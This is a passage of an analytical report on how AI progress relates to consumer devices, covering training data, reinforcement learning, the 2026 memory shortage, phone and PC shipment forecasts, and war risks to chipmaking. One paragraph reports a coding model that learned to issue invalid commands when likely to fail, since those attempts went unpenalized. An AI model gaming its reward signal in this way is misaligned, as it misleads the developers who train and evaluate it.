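That is easy for old text, which developers have already stored, but harder for new text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million web pages and corrected for the errors of AI detectors. It estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been rising by 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. The share was 12% on the most widely linked sites and 27% on the least linked, which include small businesses and personal pages. People who go online now may therefore add less human writing than you would expect from their number.

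### Rewards from tests and proof checkers

For some tasks, developers don't need a human example of the answer. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error, as AlphaZero did at board games. The method works best when a program can check the result. A typical coding exercise goes like this:

1. The developer gives the model a faulty program and a description of what it should do.
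2. The model makes several attempts at a repair, say eight, each in a separate copy of the program where it can edit files and run commands.
3. A set of tests runs on each attempt. An attempt scores 1 if it passes them all and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The training software subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.
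5. The software adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.
6. The updated model moves on to other exercises.

How much a model can learn from an exercise depends on the exercise's difficulty. If a share p of attempts succeeds, the average squared score after step 4 is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when half succeed and about 0.01 when 1% succeed. It is zero when all or none succeed, so the model learns nothing from those attempts. Developers therefore have to keep finding harder exercises as a model improves.

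For mathematics, the model can write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a proof checker then checks whether every step follows from the rules. This is stricter than a set of software tests, which can miss a fault. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

In 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of results that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. These proofs are the best evidence of what AI can do without new human text. No web page contained them, so connecting more people to the internet wouldn't have supplied them. The systems needed compute to try ideas and check them.

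They also built on centuries of existing human mathematics, hardly any of which came from phones. Outsiders can't tell how much of the progress came from reinforcement learning and how much from larger models or more attempts at each problem.

Reinforcement learning also adds to the demand for server processors, because it needs servers to run all the attempts. AI Engineer describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has its model send commands to separate servers that run the coding environments. Cursor spreads the work around because some attempts take much longer than others.

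### Learning from users

A test can show that a program works, but not that its owner likes it. Logs of chats and coding sessions record what people ask for, which answers they reject and what they write instead. Cursor has described its use of this data in unusual detail. Its Tab model suggests code as someone types and learns from whether they accept each suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

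Cursor also trains Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, on users' reactions. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in each round Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it before release. A round takes about five hours. When Cursor compared versions on real users, the new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and drew 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

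Training on reactions can also go wrong. Cursor at first ignored any attempt in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail, because they carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those attempts as failures.

The gains are modest and come on top of much other training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, started from another company's open model and was then trained on a large amount of code and on simulated tasks. But user data shows how people behave, which simulation handles badly. Jackson and colleagues write, "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it."

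User data depends on people having devices, but old devices are enough, as they are for web text. Even a weak device may be enough, since people can start Cursor's cloud agents from a phone while the agents run on a remote computer.

### Robots and cars

Robots have nothing like the web to learn from. A web page can explain how to fold a shirt, but it doesn't record how each finger moves. Good simulations are also harder to build for robots than for code, and *EgoScale* (2026) notes that collecting data with real robots is expensive. Many developers have therefore turned to video from cameras that people wear while working with their hands.

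These datasets have grown quickly. *ZEGO* (2026) lists 100 hours for EPIC-KITCHENS-100, an early collection of kitchen work, and 3,670 hours for the later Ego4D. By 2026 EgoScale was using over 20,000 hours, and a project called Dyna-2 had reached 1 million hours, according to *Open-HumanWAM* (2026).

More video has helped so far. *HumanScale* (2026) reports training on 100 to 5,000 hours of first-person video, followed by training on robot data. The error in predicting a robot's movements followed

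error = a − b × ln(hours)

so each doubling of the video reduced the error by the same amount. There was no sign of leveling off, but progress on such a curve gets expensive. The range covers a 50-fold increase, so another improvement of the same size would take 250,000 hours.

In tests on real robots, more human video also improved performance. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports a trial that increased human video from zero to 7,831 hours in four steps while keeping the robot data and the amount of training fixed. Success on four tasks requiring skilled hand movements rose at every step. ZEGO reports that in the Dyna-2 trials, going from 1,000 to 1 million hours raised the average score on 14 tasks from 20% to 53%, an average of about 11 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

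People and robots move differently. *EgoStudy* (2026) notes that this can reduce what a robot learns from human video, even when the person's hands are tracked accurately.

Recording this much video requires relatively few cameras. A camera worn four hours a day, 250 days a year, records 1,000 hours, so a thousand cameras could record a million hours in a year, as much as Dyna-2 used. If scores kept rising by 11 points with each tenfold increase in video, reaching 86% would take about 1 billion hours, or a million cameras for a year. Manufacturers made 7,000 times that many image sensors in 2020. Paying the wearers $10 an hour would cost $10 billion, so labor would probably be a bigger obstacle than equipment.

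Variety is harder to buy, because a paid crew films in fewer homes than millions of customers with camera glasses would. HumanScale attributes its gains partly to the range of objects, skills and places in its video. ZEGO describes another approach, searching ordinary web videos for useful first-person clips, which relies on consumers' cameras, including those bought years ago.

For self-driving cars, the size of the fleet matters because dangerous situations are rare. If a particular situation occurs once every million kilometers, 1,000 company cars that each drive 50,000 kilometers a year would record it 50 times a year, while a million customers' cars that each drive 15,000 kilometers a year would record it 15,000 times. Tesla has used its customers' cars to collect such data. A large consumer fleet is helpful but not essential, since Waymo built a driverless taxi service mainly with its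 own cars and simulation.

### Which AI still needs devices for its data

AI that has to deal with people and their surroundings is the best case for continued dependence on devices. A household robot has to work in kitchens where no paid crew has collected data. A chat assistant needs information about new products, new slang and what annoys its users. New users can still add a lot of data in languages with little text online. As more of the web becomes AI-generated, direct evidence of what people do and want will probably become more valuable, and most of it comes through their devices.

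Mathematics and much of programming are the best case against the claim that advanced AI depends on data from consumer devices, because a computer can check the answers without new data from those devices. AI in these fields started from human work, but developers already have copies of that work, and further progress depends mainly on compute and a supply of good problems. AI with these skills is also the most likely to speed up AI research, since so much of that research consists of writing and testing code.

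Most other AI falls between these cases, but closer to the second. Assistants need many active users but few new devices, and robots need recordings that companies could collect with a small fraction of the cameras made today. A fairly small electronics industry could supply these devices and cameras.

Robots that learn on the job could become an exception. If they improved by sharing with each other what they learned in their owners' homes, the data would grow with the number of robots sold, and their makers would need a large consumer market for the data as well as the income.

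## 2025 and 2026: the memory shortage cuts phone and computer production

In the third quarter of 2026, phone makers shipped 255.3 million phones, 22% fewer than a year earlier. *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, calls this the steepest fall of any quarter so far. AI companies were buying more chips than ever at the time, which suggests that AI progress doesn't follow device sales. The memory in those chips was a large part of the reason phone makers couldn't build more phones.

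### How AI orders leave less memory for phones

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had 87% of the DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026. They make memory for phones, PCs and AI servers in the same limited factory space. Building more takes years, so in the short run they can make more memory for AI only by making less for other customers. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) calls this a zero-sum game, in which each wafer used to make HBM for an Nvidia accelerator is unavailable to phone and laptop makers.

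HBM also needs more wafer area for each gigabyte. Its chips carry extra connections, and a fault in one layer can spoil a whole stack. In 2024 Micron said that HBM3E, the newest type at the time, took about three times as many wafers as ordinary DDR5 memory for the same number of gigabytes. It expected a higher ratio for the next type, HBM4. If a company uses a share h of its wafers for HBM and the ratio is r, its total output in gigabytes, compared with making only ordinary memory, is

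1 − h + h/r

Suppose r is 3 and the company raises h from 10% to 25%. For every 100 gigabytes of ordinary memory it could have made, its actual output of ordinary memory falls from 90 gigabytes to 75, and its HBM output rises from 3.3 to 8.3. Supplying 5 more gigabytes for AI therefore leaves 15 fewer for its other customers.

AI data centers need ordinary DRAM and flash storage too, so phone makers can get less memory even in a year when total output rises. In December 2025 IDC expected DRAM supply to grow by 16% in 2026 and flash by 17%, both below the usual rate. Suppose data centers took 40 of every 100 gigabytes in 2025 and wanted 70 in 2026. With supply at 116, everyone else would get 46 instead of 60. (These shares are invented, because the memory makers don't publish the real ones.)

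Large customers reserve much of the output in advance. SK Hynix has said that long-term agreements already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, Herbst (2026) reports in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*. IDC estimates that about half of the industry's DRAM and flash capacity is committed, but AI's share of that half is uncertain. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) attributes all of it to AI customers, while Baburajan (2026), in *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027*, describes the estimate as covering both AI orders and multiyear supply agreements. Some of those agreements are probably with phone makers, since IDC says Apple and Samsung can secure memory 12 to 24 months ahead.

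Smaller device makers have to bid for the memory that is left, and even companies with supply contracts may not get enough. Gerry Chen, chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that sells memory products, said in November that the company couldn't get enough volume under its contracts and had to buy more on the open market. He put open-market prices at 30% to 50% above contract prices, according to Herbst.

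### Why the cheapest phones go first

The contract price of a 16-gigabit (two-gigabyte) DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Phones use a different type of DRAM, which is priced separately, but phone makers have faced similar increases. IDC reported in October 2026 that memory costs had risen about 350% in a year. The increases slowed to a little over 10% in the third quarter, but IDC expects costs to rise another 20% to 30% in the fourth.

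Makers of cheap phones can absorb little of such increases. Counterpoint Research, whose figures Baburajan cites, found that memory had risen from 20% of a low-end phone's component cost in the third quarter of 2025 to 54%. A phone with $60 of parts in 2025, for example, would have had $12 of memory. If the other parts still cost $48 and memory is now 54% of the total, the memory costs about $56 and all the parts about $104. The maker has to cover another $44 on a phone that may have sold for $100.

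A rough comparison of income per gigabyte shows why AI companies can outbid the makers of such phones, though not necessarily Apple.

| Product | Price | Memory | Income per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap phone | $100 | 4 GB | $25 |
| Premium phone | $1,100 | 12 GB | $92 |
| AI accelerator | $30,000 | 200 GB of HBM | $150, or $50 after allowing for HBM's use of wafers |

These prices are illustrative. At September's DDR5 price of $24 a gigabyte, the memory alone would cost nearly all the income from the cheap phone. For the same wafer area, the accelerator brings in twice as much as the cheap phone but less than the premium phone.

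*Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, August 2026) forecast that Android phone shipments would fall 24.3% that year and iPhone shipments only 1.3%. Sales of phones under $100 had already fallen by almost 60% in the second quarter.

IDC's latest forecast is that shipments of phones under $200 will fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. That drop of 353 million is larger than the 314 million decline it expects for the whole market, so shipments of phones above $200 should rise slightly, from about 734 million to 773 million. Some of this shift is only reclassification, because a model that cost $180 in 2025 and costs $230 in 2027 is still on sale but now counts as a phone above $200.

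Makers are also putting less memory in each device. IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) gives the example of a phone that now comes with 8 gigabytes of memory, when a year earlier it would have had 12 at the same price. It adds that PCs with less memory are worse at running AI models on the device. If people use AI in data centers instead, they add to the demand that caused the shortage.

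### IDC's forecasts for phones and PCs

IDC underestimated the shortage at first. In November 2025 it expected phone shipments to fall by only 0.9% in 2026, according to Developing Telecoms (2026). A month later it kept that forecast but published two worse scenarios. By February 2026 its main forecast was worse than either of them.

| Date of forecast | Phones, 2026 | Phones, 2027 | Phones, 2028 | PCs, 2026 | PCs, 2027 |
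|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −0.9% | – | – | −2.4% | – |
| December 2025, worst scenario | −5.2% | – | – | −8.9% | – |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | +1.9% | +5.2% | −11.3% | Flat |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | −1.1% | +5.5% | – | – |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | About −3% | – | – | – |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | −12.6% | +3.1% | −13.9% | −11.2% |

The August figure for 2027 is an inference from later reports that IDC had cut its forecast by 72 million phones since then.

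Between August and December, IDC raised its forecast for 2026 by about 35 million phones and cut its forecast for 2027 by 72 million, which lowered the two-year total by less than 2%. IDC noted in October that some companies had raised production because they expected parts to be scarcer in 2027, which explains part of the change. The 12.6% fall forecast for 2027 therefore looks worse than it is, because some phones that would have shipped that year are shipping in 2026.

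Comparing 2026 with 2025 also exaggerates the fall a little. IDC says phone and PC makers rushed to ship products in late 2025 before memory prices rose further, which raised that year's shipments.

Counterpoint Research agrees with IDC about 2026 but expects higher shipments than IDC does in 2027 and 2028. According to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026), Counterpoint expects 81 phones to ship in 2027 and 86 in 2028 for every 100 shipped in 2025. IDC's forecasts imply 75 and 78. The gap for 2027 is about 75 million phones. IDC's forecasts have changed so much in a year that either firm's could be off by that much.

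PC shipments are falling at about the same rate as phone shipments. About 296 million PCs shipped in 2025. IDC expects 255 million to ship in 2026 and 227 million in 2027, the fewest since 2005, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026).

Shipments of phone processors are down nearly 20% in 2026, more than shipments of phones themselves (Wang 2026, *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*). One possible reason is that phone makers are using up processors they already had. Another is that the companies selling processors to phone makers mostly supply Android phones, because Apple designs its own processors, and IDC now expects Android shipments to fall by 21.4%.

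### Fewer devices, more AI compute

This makes 2026 close to a natural experiment, in which events outside researchers' control change one thing and researchers can observe another. Device production fell sharply, and Epoch AI tracked the computing power of AI chips.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | −22% |
| Phones shipped, IDC forecast | 2025 to 2026 | −14% |
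| PCs shipped, IDC forecast | 2025 to 2026 | −14% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Each year since 2024 | × 2.5 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold to date | Year to mid-2026 | × 2.6 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | Year to mid-2026 | × 4.6 |

The quarterly figure comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, and the last two figures come from Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Capacity to run agents grew faster than raw computing power because newer chips get more useful work out of each calculation when they run a finished model.

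Growth in AI chip sales has slowed, but most of the slowdown came well before phone sales fell. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies were buying Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 they have grown about 2.5-fold a year. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in volume. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Broadcom, another large supplier, doubled its shipments of computing power in Google's TPU accelerators in a single quarter.

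These figures are evidence against the simplest form of the dependence claim, that AI compute rises and falls with the number of devices made. Anyone using phone shipments to predict AI chip sales would have got the direction wrong. However, the four links between devices and AI need to be considered separately, and the shortage tests some of them much better than others.

The link through factory costs depends on phone makers' spending, which is not falling. IDC's figures imply that the phone market will grow from about $577 billion in 2025 to $638 billion in 2026, because the average price is rising from about $455 to $586. Phone makers are almost certainly paying memory companies more for less memory. TSMC's phone revenue also hardly changed in the year to the third quarter. Chip factories are supplying many fewer phones but have lost little income, so the episode is weak evidence of what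 would happen if they lost the income too.

The shortage tests the data link even less, because people keep using the phones they have. IDC's forecasts imply that about 490 million fewer phones will ship over 2026 and 2027 than if shipments had stayed at their 2025 level. Even if each missing phone left one person offline, that would be about 8% of the world's 6.3 billion internet users. The real effect is much smaller, since most buyers already own a phone and IDC finds that many are keeping theirs longer. The effect on subscriptions and advertising is also small for the same reason.

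### Problems with the experiment

The most serious problem with this evidence is that AI demand caused most of the fall in device production. A researcher testing whether AI needs phones would want phone production to fall for an unrelated reason. Here, chipmakers moved memory supply from devices to AI. The result shows that AI can grow while device production falls, at least in the short term, but not whether device sales had been funding the chip manufacturing that AI relies on.

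Memory prices rose more than fivefold, which shows that production fell because memory was scarce, not because consumers had lost interest in phones. Weak demand for phones would have left memory makers with too much DRAM, and prices would have dropped. The higher prices also give memory makers a strong reason to expand their factories.

The 2023 memory downturn is better evidence that AI can get through a slump in consumer demand. Phone and PC makers had bought too much memory during the pandemic and cut their orders. DRAM prices fell steeply, and the three leading DRAM makers all lost money on memory and reduced production. AI computing power still had its fastest growth of recent years. However, AI used only a small part of the world's DRAM at the time, so a similar slump in memory investment would hurt it more now.

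The war between the United States and Iran also affected phone makers in 2026 by raising their oil and transport costs, according to IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026). But IDC lowered its forecast by only one percentage point between February and May, and it attributed part of that cut to the memory shortage, so the war's effect is too small to serve as a separate test.

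The evidence also covers less than a year of the shortage. Epoch AI's estimates run to the middle of 2026, while the worst quarter for phones so far began in July. In February IDC expected phone shipments to fall by only 6.8% in the first quarter, and PC makers were still shipping more than IDC had forecast. TSMC's sales of high-performance chips rose by about two-thirds in the year to the third quarter, which suggests that AI growth continued through the summer.

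AI companies also still buy memory from factories that device makers' orders helped pay for. The plants due to open in 2027 and 2028 will provide better evidence of whether AI depends on consumer electronics, because their owners are building them mainly for AI.

The memory shortage is also holding AI back. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, treat HBM as the bottleneck in producing AI hardware, so they estimate future accelerator output from expected HBM shipments. Limited advanced packaging has also constrained TSMC's customers, so some companies may be short of memory and others of packaging. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

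With enough memory, AI computing power would therefore probably have grown by more than 2.6 times. Some of the chips in Epoch AI's count may be idle, because data center companies sometimes buy chips before they have the electricity to run them, according to TechSpot. Neither point changes the direction of the result. But AI companies are paying more for memory because of the shortage, partly because they are bidding against phone and PC makers. For now, a smaller device market could make compute cheaper.

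### Who will go without a phone

The people most likely to lose access live where cheap phones make up most of the market. IDC's regional forecasts for 2026, from May, give some idea of the differences:

- Middle East and Africa: down 23%
- Central and Eastern Europe: down 19%
- Asia and the Pacific, without Japan and China: down 14%
- China: down 13%
- North America: down 6.3%

In North America, 60% of phones shipped in the first quarter cost over $800, and long interest-free payment plans make the price increase easier to manage. In 2025, phones under $150 made up nearly 60% of shipments in Africa and 30% in India, according to IDC. More than 360 million of these phones were sold worldwide. Many of their makers plan to switch to models above $200, but few people in these markets buy phones at that price.

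The shortage should reduce the number of new internet users more than the number of existing ones, because people who already have a phone can usually wait to buy another, unlike those who have never had one. Some people will buy used phones, which IDC says are already selling faster, but that supply depends on owners elsewhere being willing to sell, and many of them are keeping their old phones for longer. Others may go back to basic phones without apps. IDC expects smartphones below $50 to disappear.

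The effect on AI training data would be small even in a bad case. If nobody new came online for two years, there would be about 400 million fewer people online than otherwise, and the yearly flow of new text would be about 6% smaller. The loss would be more serious for AI in languages with little text online. The people left offline would be affected most, because they would go without maps, banking and messaging as well as AI.

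### What to expect in 2027 and 2028

In most forecasts, the shortage lasts through 2027. IDC expects meaningful relief only in the second half of 2028. It expects the average phone price to peak in the second quarter of that year and to be $685 for the full year, almost the same as in 2027. Chen expects the worst period to last until the middle of 2027, with no balance between supply and demand before late 2028. SK Hynix has given a date of 2030. Chen's company and SK Hynix are both making record profits from high prices, and customers who fear a long shortage are more likely to sign long contracts, so their warnings deserve some suspicion. IDC, which has less to gain, gives a date similar to Chen's.

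Gangwar reports that IDC expects AI and servers to get the capacity from new factories first, so it forecasts that phone shipments will rise only 3.1% in 2028, leaving the market 22% smaller than in 2025. PC shipments would rise 4%.

All this assumes that AI demand keeps growing. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points to the risk of overcapacity. Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, expects the new plants to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028 and warns that memory booms have always ended when new supply arrived.

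A memory shortage can quickly turn into a glut if AI demand merely stops growing while new plants open. Suppose the industry makes 100 units of memory and data centers buy half. New plants then raise output to 130. If data centers now buy 80, other customers still get 50, and their shortage doesn't ease. If data centers still buy only 50, other customers have to absorb 80, which is 60% more than before, and prices would have to fall a long way to persuade them to buy that much.

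Long-term contracts give memory makers some protection, though customers may try to renegotiate if market prices fall well below what they agreed to pay. The most obvious buyers for surplus memory are phone and PC makers, which could restore the memory they cut from their devices and start selling cheap models again. IDC doubts that phones under $100 will be viable even after supply recovers in 2028, because it expects memory prices to settle at a permanently higher level. Shih's account of earlier booms suggests otherwise, and a glut would probably bring many of those phones back.

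How fast that happened would also matter for AI. In 2023 memory makers responded to losses by cutting production and investment. If they did so again, AI companies would be short of HBM when their demand recovered. Device makers could limit the memory makers' losses by buying the surplus, but some of the smaller Android companies that would buy the most may have closed by then.

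## 2022 to 2026: forecasts of war and a halt in chip production

The memory shortage shifted chips from phones to AI, but a war could cut off the supply to both. From 2022 on, several forecasters argued that AI would stall because the world would lose its most advanced chip factories, most of them in Taiwan. Because these forecasts are about a halt in chip production rather than phone production, they don't depend on whether consumers pay for the factories.

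### Schneider's forecast of 15 lost years

In 2022 Jordan Schneider, who runs a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, considered what would happen if war or an embargo destroyed Taiwan's chip industry. He thought that replacing it would cost trillions of dollars and that world chip production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. New factories and machines take years to build, and engineering know-how takes longer to recover.

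Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, told Schneider that Google and Amazon would have to manage with the chips they already owned, so cloud computing would more or less stop growing. Other countries would need at least a few years to build new factories, he said, and those factories might produce too few working chips per wafer because TSMC keeps its methods secret. That would leave the industry at least a decade behind. Hassan Khan, who has a doctorate in engineering and public policy, expected some engineers to leave Taiwan and help factories elsewhere after a delay.

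Taiwan has only about a fifth of the world's chipmaking capacity across old and new processes, so losing it wouldn't by itself take total output back 20 years. Schneider's figure also depends on the claim that Samsung and Intel couldn't make chips without Taiwanese materials and parts, which would also take years to replace. This may be too pessimistic. Chipmakers found substitutes within a week of the resin plant explosion in 1993, although a war would cut off many materials at once.

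For AI, the newest factories matter more than the total. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. It announced the second in 2022 and expects to start production in 2027. Each plant therefore takes four to five years, even with full help from TSMC's engineers in Taiwan. A large replacement would probably take at least five years. Fifteen years is plausible mainly if most of those engineers never worked in the industry again.

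### A 30% chance that war delays AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put a number on the risk. They were entering a forecasting contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. The question was whether, by 2043, AI would be able to do nearly all economically valuable work at human cost or less, which they called transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence). They put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI beyond that year at 75%. So

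chance that war derails AI = 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30

which leaves a 70% chance of avoiding derailment.

They thought the risk was so high partly because China had said openly that it intended to reunify with Taiwan, and its military was working towards being able to invade. They expected sanctions to shut down most of the world's AI chip production even if an invasion led to no wider war. They also thought that progress in AI would make war more likely, because a country such as Russia might attack if it saw that a rival's AI was about to destroy its export markets and military power.

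War is one of ten conditions in the forecast, and not the main reason for its low result. The others include inventing the algorithms (60%), getting the cost of running the AI below $25 an hour (16%) and avoiding derailment by regulation (70%). Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4%. Even if peace were certain, the result would be only about 0.6%.

The 75% figure also depends on the deadline. Suppose that without a war transformative AI would be equally likely to arrive at any time in the last L years before the deadline. A delay of d years then pushes it past the deadline with probability

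d / L

when d is no larger than L. A five-year delay has a 50% chance of doing so if L is ten, and a 75% chance would take a delay of seven and a half years. In a later exchange, one of the two forecasters suggested that losing TSMC would cost "a few years", with perhaps a 50% chance of missing the deadline. Using that figure for every severe war would lower the risk of derailment from 30% to 20%, though some wars would do more damage than the loss of one company. In most of these cases AI would arrive late, not never, which supports only the weak version of the dependence claim.

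A critic replied that AI could manage without TSMC. Samsung had started 3-nanometer production before TSMC, although reportedly with poor yields. Samsung was perhaps one generation behind TSMC, and Intel two. The critic added that Nvidia had recently used Samsung to make its best chips. Samsung had made the chips for most of Nvidia's recent gaming cards, but not for its A100 accelerator.

The forecasters agreed that AI was possible without TSMC, but listed what it would require. Nvidia would have to bid for Samsung's capacity, and Samsung would have to get out of contracts with other customers. Engineers from both companies would then adapt Nvidia's designs to Samsung's process, make new masks (the stencils that carry a chip's pattern) and deal with early faults. Samsung would also have to build more factories, since all TSMC's other customers would want capacity too. The forecasters doubted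 that Nvidia could outbid Apple, one of those customers, which by their figure was making about $10 billion of profit a month at the time and would lose it without chips.

That doubt is now out of date, because Nvidia's data-center sales rose from an average of about $1.3 billion a month in the year to January 2023 to $16 billion a month in the year to January 2026. The company could probably outbid most phone makers today, and perhaps Apple. But Samsung's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about a twelfth of TSMC's, so Nvidia could replace only a small part of the loss even if Samsung gave it every wafer.

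### Zeihan's case that advanced chipmaking will end

Peter Zeihan expects the breakdown of world trade, or deglobalization, to end advanced chipmaking within about a decade, even without a war over Taiwan. According to Zeihan, around 9,000 companies contribute to an advanced chip, and about half of them make one product for one customer. If a few of these companies stopped, nobody could make the chip. As existing data centers wore out, he thinks, AI would go from something anyone can use on a phone to something only a handful of governments and corporations could run.

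Countries do depend on each other for chips. *Chips and Chokepoints* (Regan, 2026) quotes Chris Miller as saying that no country can make even "a moderately advanced chip on its own". The United States has the largest share of the industry, but it relies on Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China for essential steps.

It's less clear that losing any one company would stop production. Suppose each of 4,500 single-product companies had a 1-in-1,000 chance every year of failing in a way that halted all advanced chipmaking. The chance of getting through a year without a halt would be

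0.999^4,500 ≈ 1%

Yet twenty years without a halt in chip production suggest that each company's risk of causing one is below about 1 in 30,000 per year, if failures are independent. Most of the thousands of single points of failure therefore can't be as dangerous as they sound. When a supplier fails, customers draw on stocks, find other suppliers or help repair the damage, as they did after the accidents of 1993 and 2011.

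Zeihan considers ASML's EUV lithography machines the weakest link, partly because ASML relies on hundreds of specialized suppliers. If ASML stopped work, foundries could keep using their existing scanners until spare parts ran out, but they couldn't expand. The loss would be serious because 5-nanometer and newer processes, which all need EUV, brought in 69% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

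Even so, Zeihan accepts that foundries could still use the older deep ultraviolet machines to make chips at around 7 nanometers. Nvidia's A100 was a 7-nanometer chip, and companies trained many of the large language models of the early 2020s on it. Losing EUV alone would set AI hardware back to about 2020. Compute would be much more expensive and use more power, but large-scale AI wouldn't end. For deglobalization to end it, the older production lines would also have to stop, and they too need materials from many countries.

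The prediction that only a few owners would keep AI is the weakest part of the argument. Zeihan points out that a leading model fits on a few portable drives, while the data centers that run it are scarce and expensive. But the chips in use when production halted would be enough for everyone using AI at the time. Access would shrink only as chips failed or their owners found more valuable uses for them. Cloud companies make money by renting out compute, and would probably raise prices before turning all their customers away. Cheap everyday chat might remain available while large teams of AI agents became unaffordable, although a government at war could seize the chips.

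Zeihan's argument is much stronger if many links in the supply chain fail together. A war between China and the United States over Taiwan could stop TSMC's factories, most advanced packaging and exports of Chinese gallium in the same week. ASML's engineers might not be able to reach the scanners they service, and suppliers that had lost their only customer could go bankrupt before production resumed. The estimate of 1 in 30,000 does not apply to such a war, because it assumes that companies fail independently. Rebuilding would also be slow. Zeihan estimates that it would take 15 to 20 years or more, and he complains that governments have paid for factories while neglecting materials, masks and packaging. Even in peacetime, TSMC needs five to seven years for a new process.

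Such a war could plausibly stop production of leading-edge chips almost completely for years. That makes Zeihan's forecast about as likely as the war itself, rather than close to certain. So far, trade seems to have become more restricted but not to have collapsed. In 2026 several governments limited exports of chips or of the materials used to make them, while TSMC expanded in the United States, Japan and Germany. The decade Zeihan's forecast covers isn't over, so this doesn't refute it yet.

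### How long the existing accelerators would last

How quickly AI would shrink after a halt depends on the age of the accelerators already in use. If the compute that companies add each year grows by a factor g, the share of the fleet that is less than a years old is

1 − g^(−a)

ignoring the few chips that have already retired. With growth of about 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate, about 60% of the fleet is under a year old. In 2022 a reader of Schneider's forecast wondered whether chip factories could be doubling the world's stock of computing power every 18 months, and found the idea too extreme to believe. The computing power of AI chips now doubles in about nine.

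If every chip works for exactly L years and then fails, the share still running t years after production stops is

(1 − g^(−(L − t))) / (1 − g^(−L))

The table applies this to the two ends of Zeihan's range of three to six years.

| Years after the halt | Still running, three-year life | Still running, six-year life | Size of the fleet if growth had continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 2.5 times |
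| 2 | 64% | 98% | 6.25 times |
| 3 | None | 94% | 16 times |
| 4 | None | 84% | 39 times |
| 5 | None | 60% | 98 times |

After two years, most of the existing fleet would still be running, even with the shorter life. But the fleet would be only about a tenth as large as it would have been without the halt, mostly because it had stopped growing. People who could still use the same chatbot might hardly notice the halt at first, but a developer who had planned to train a model with six times as much compute would have to cancel or wait.

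The last column becomes less realistic in later years, because a shortage of power or money could slow growth even without a war. Slower growth would also mean that the chips in use were older, on average, when production stopped. At 1.5-fold growth a year, only about 37% of chips with a six-year life would still be running five years after the halt.

Chips fail at different ages. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, faults in the accelerators or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days, equivalent to 9% of the chips a year. If every fault had destroyed a chip and the rate stayed the same, 62% would be left after five years and 39% after ten. The actual loss is probably smaller, since engineers can fix some faults with a restart or a repair, though failures may become more common as chips age. Training also puts a heavy load on chips, and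 their owners could run them at lower power to make them last longer.

The six-year figure may reflect accounting more than wear, since large cloud companies typically write off the cost of a server over five or six years. In 2025 Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old accelerators were still fully in use.

Other parts might fail first. A server also needs memory, network equipment, cooling fans and cheap power-management chips, and a halt in all chipmaking would cut off spares for most of these. Owners could take parts from broken servers, so the number of working machines would fall gradually. A war could also destroy the machines. In 2026, Iranian strikes hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, according to Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry*.

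### The Iran war and the supply of helium

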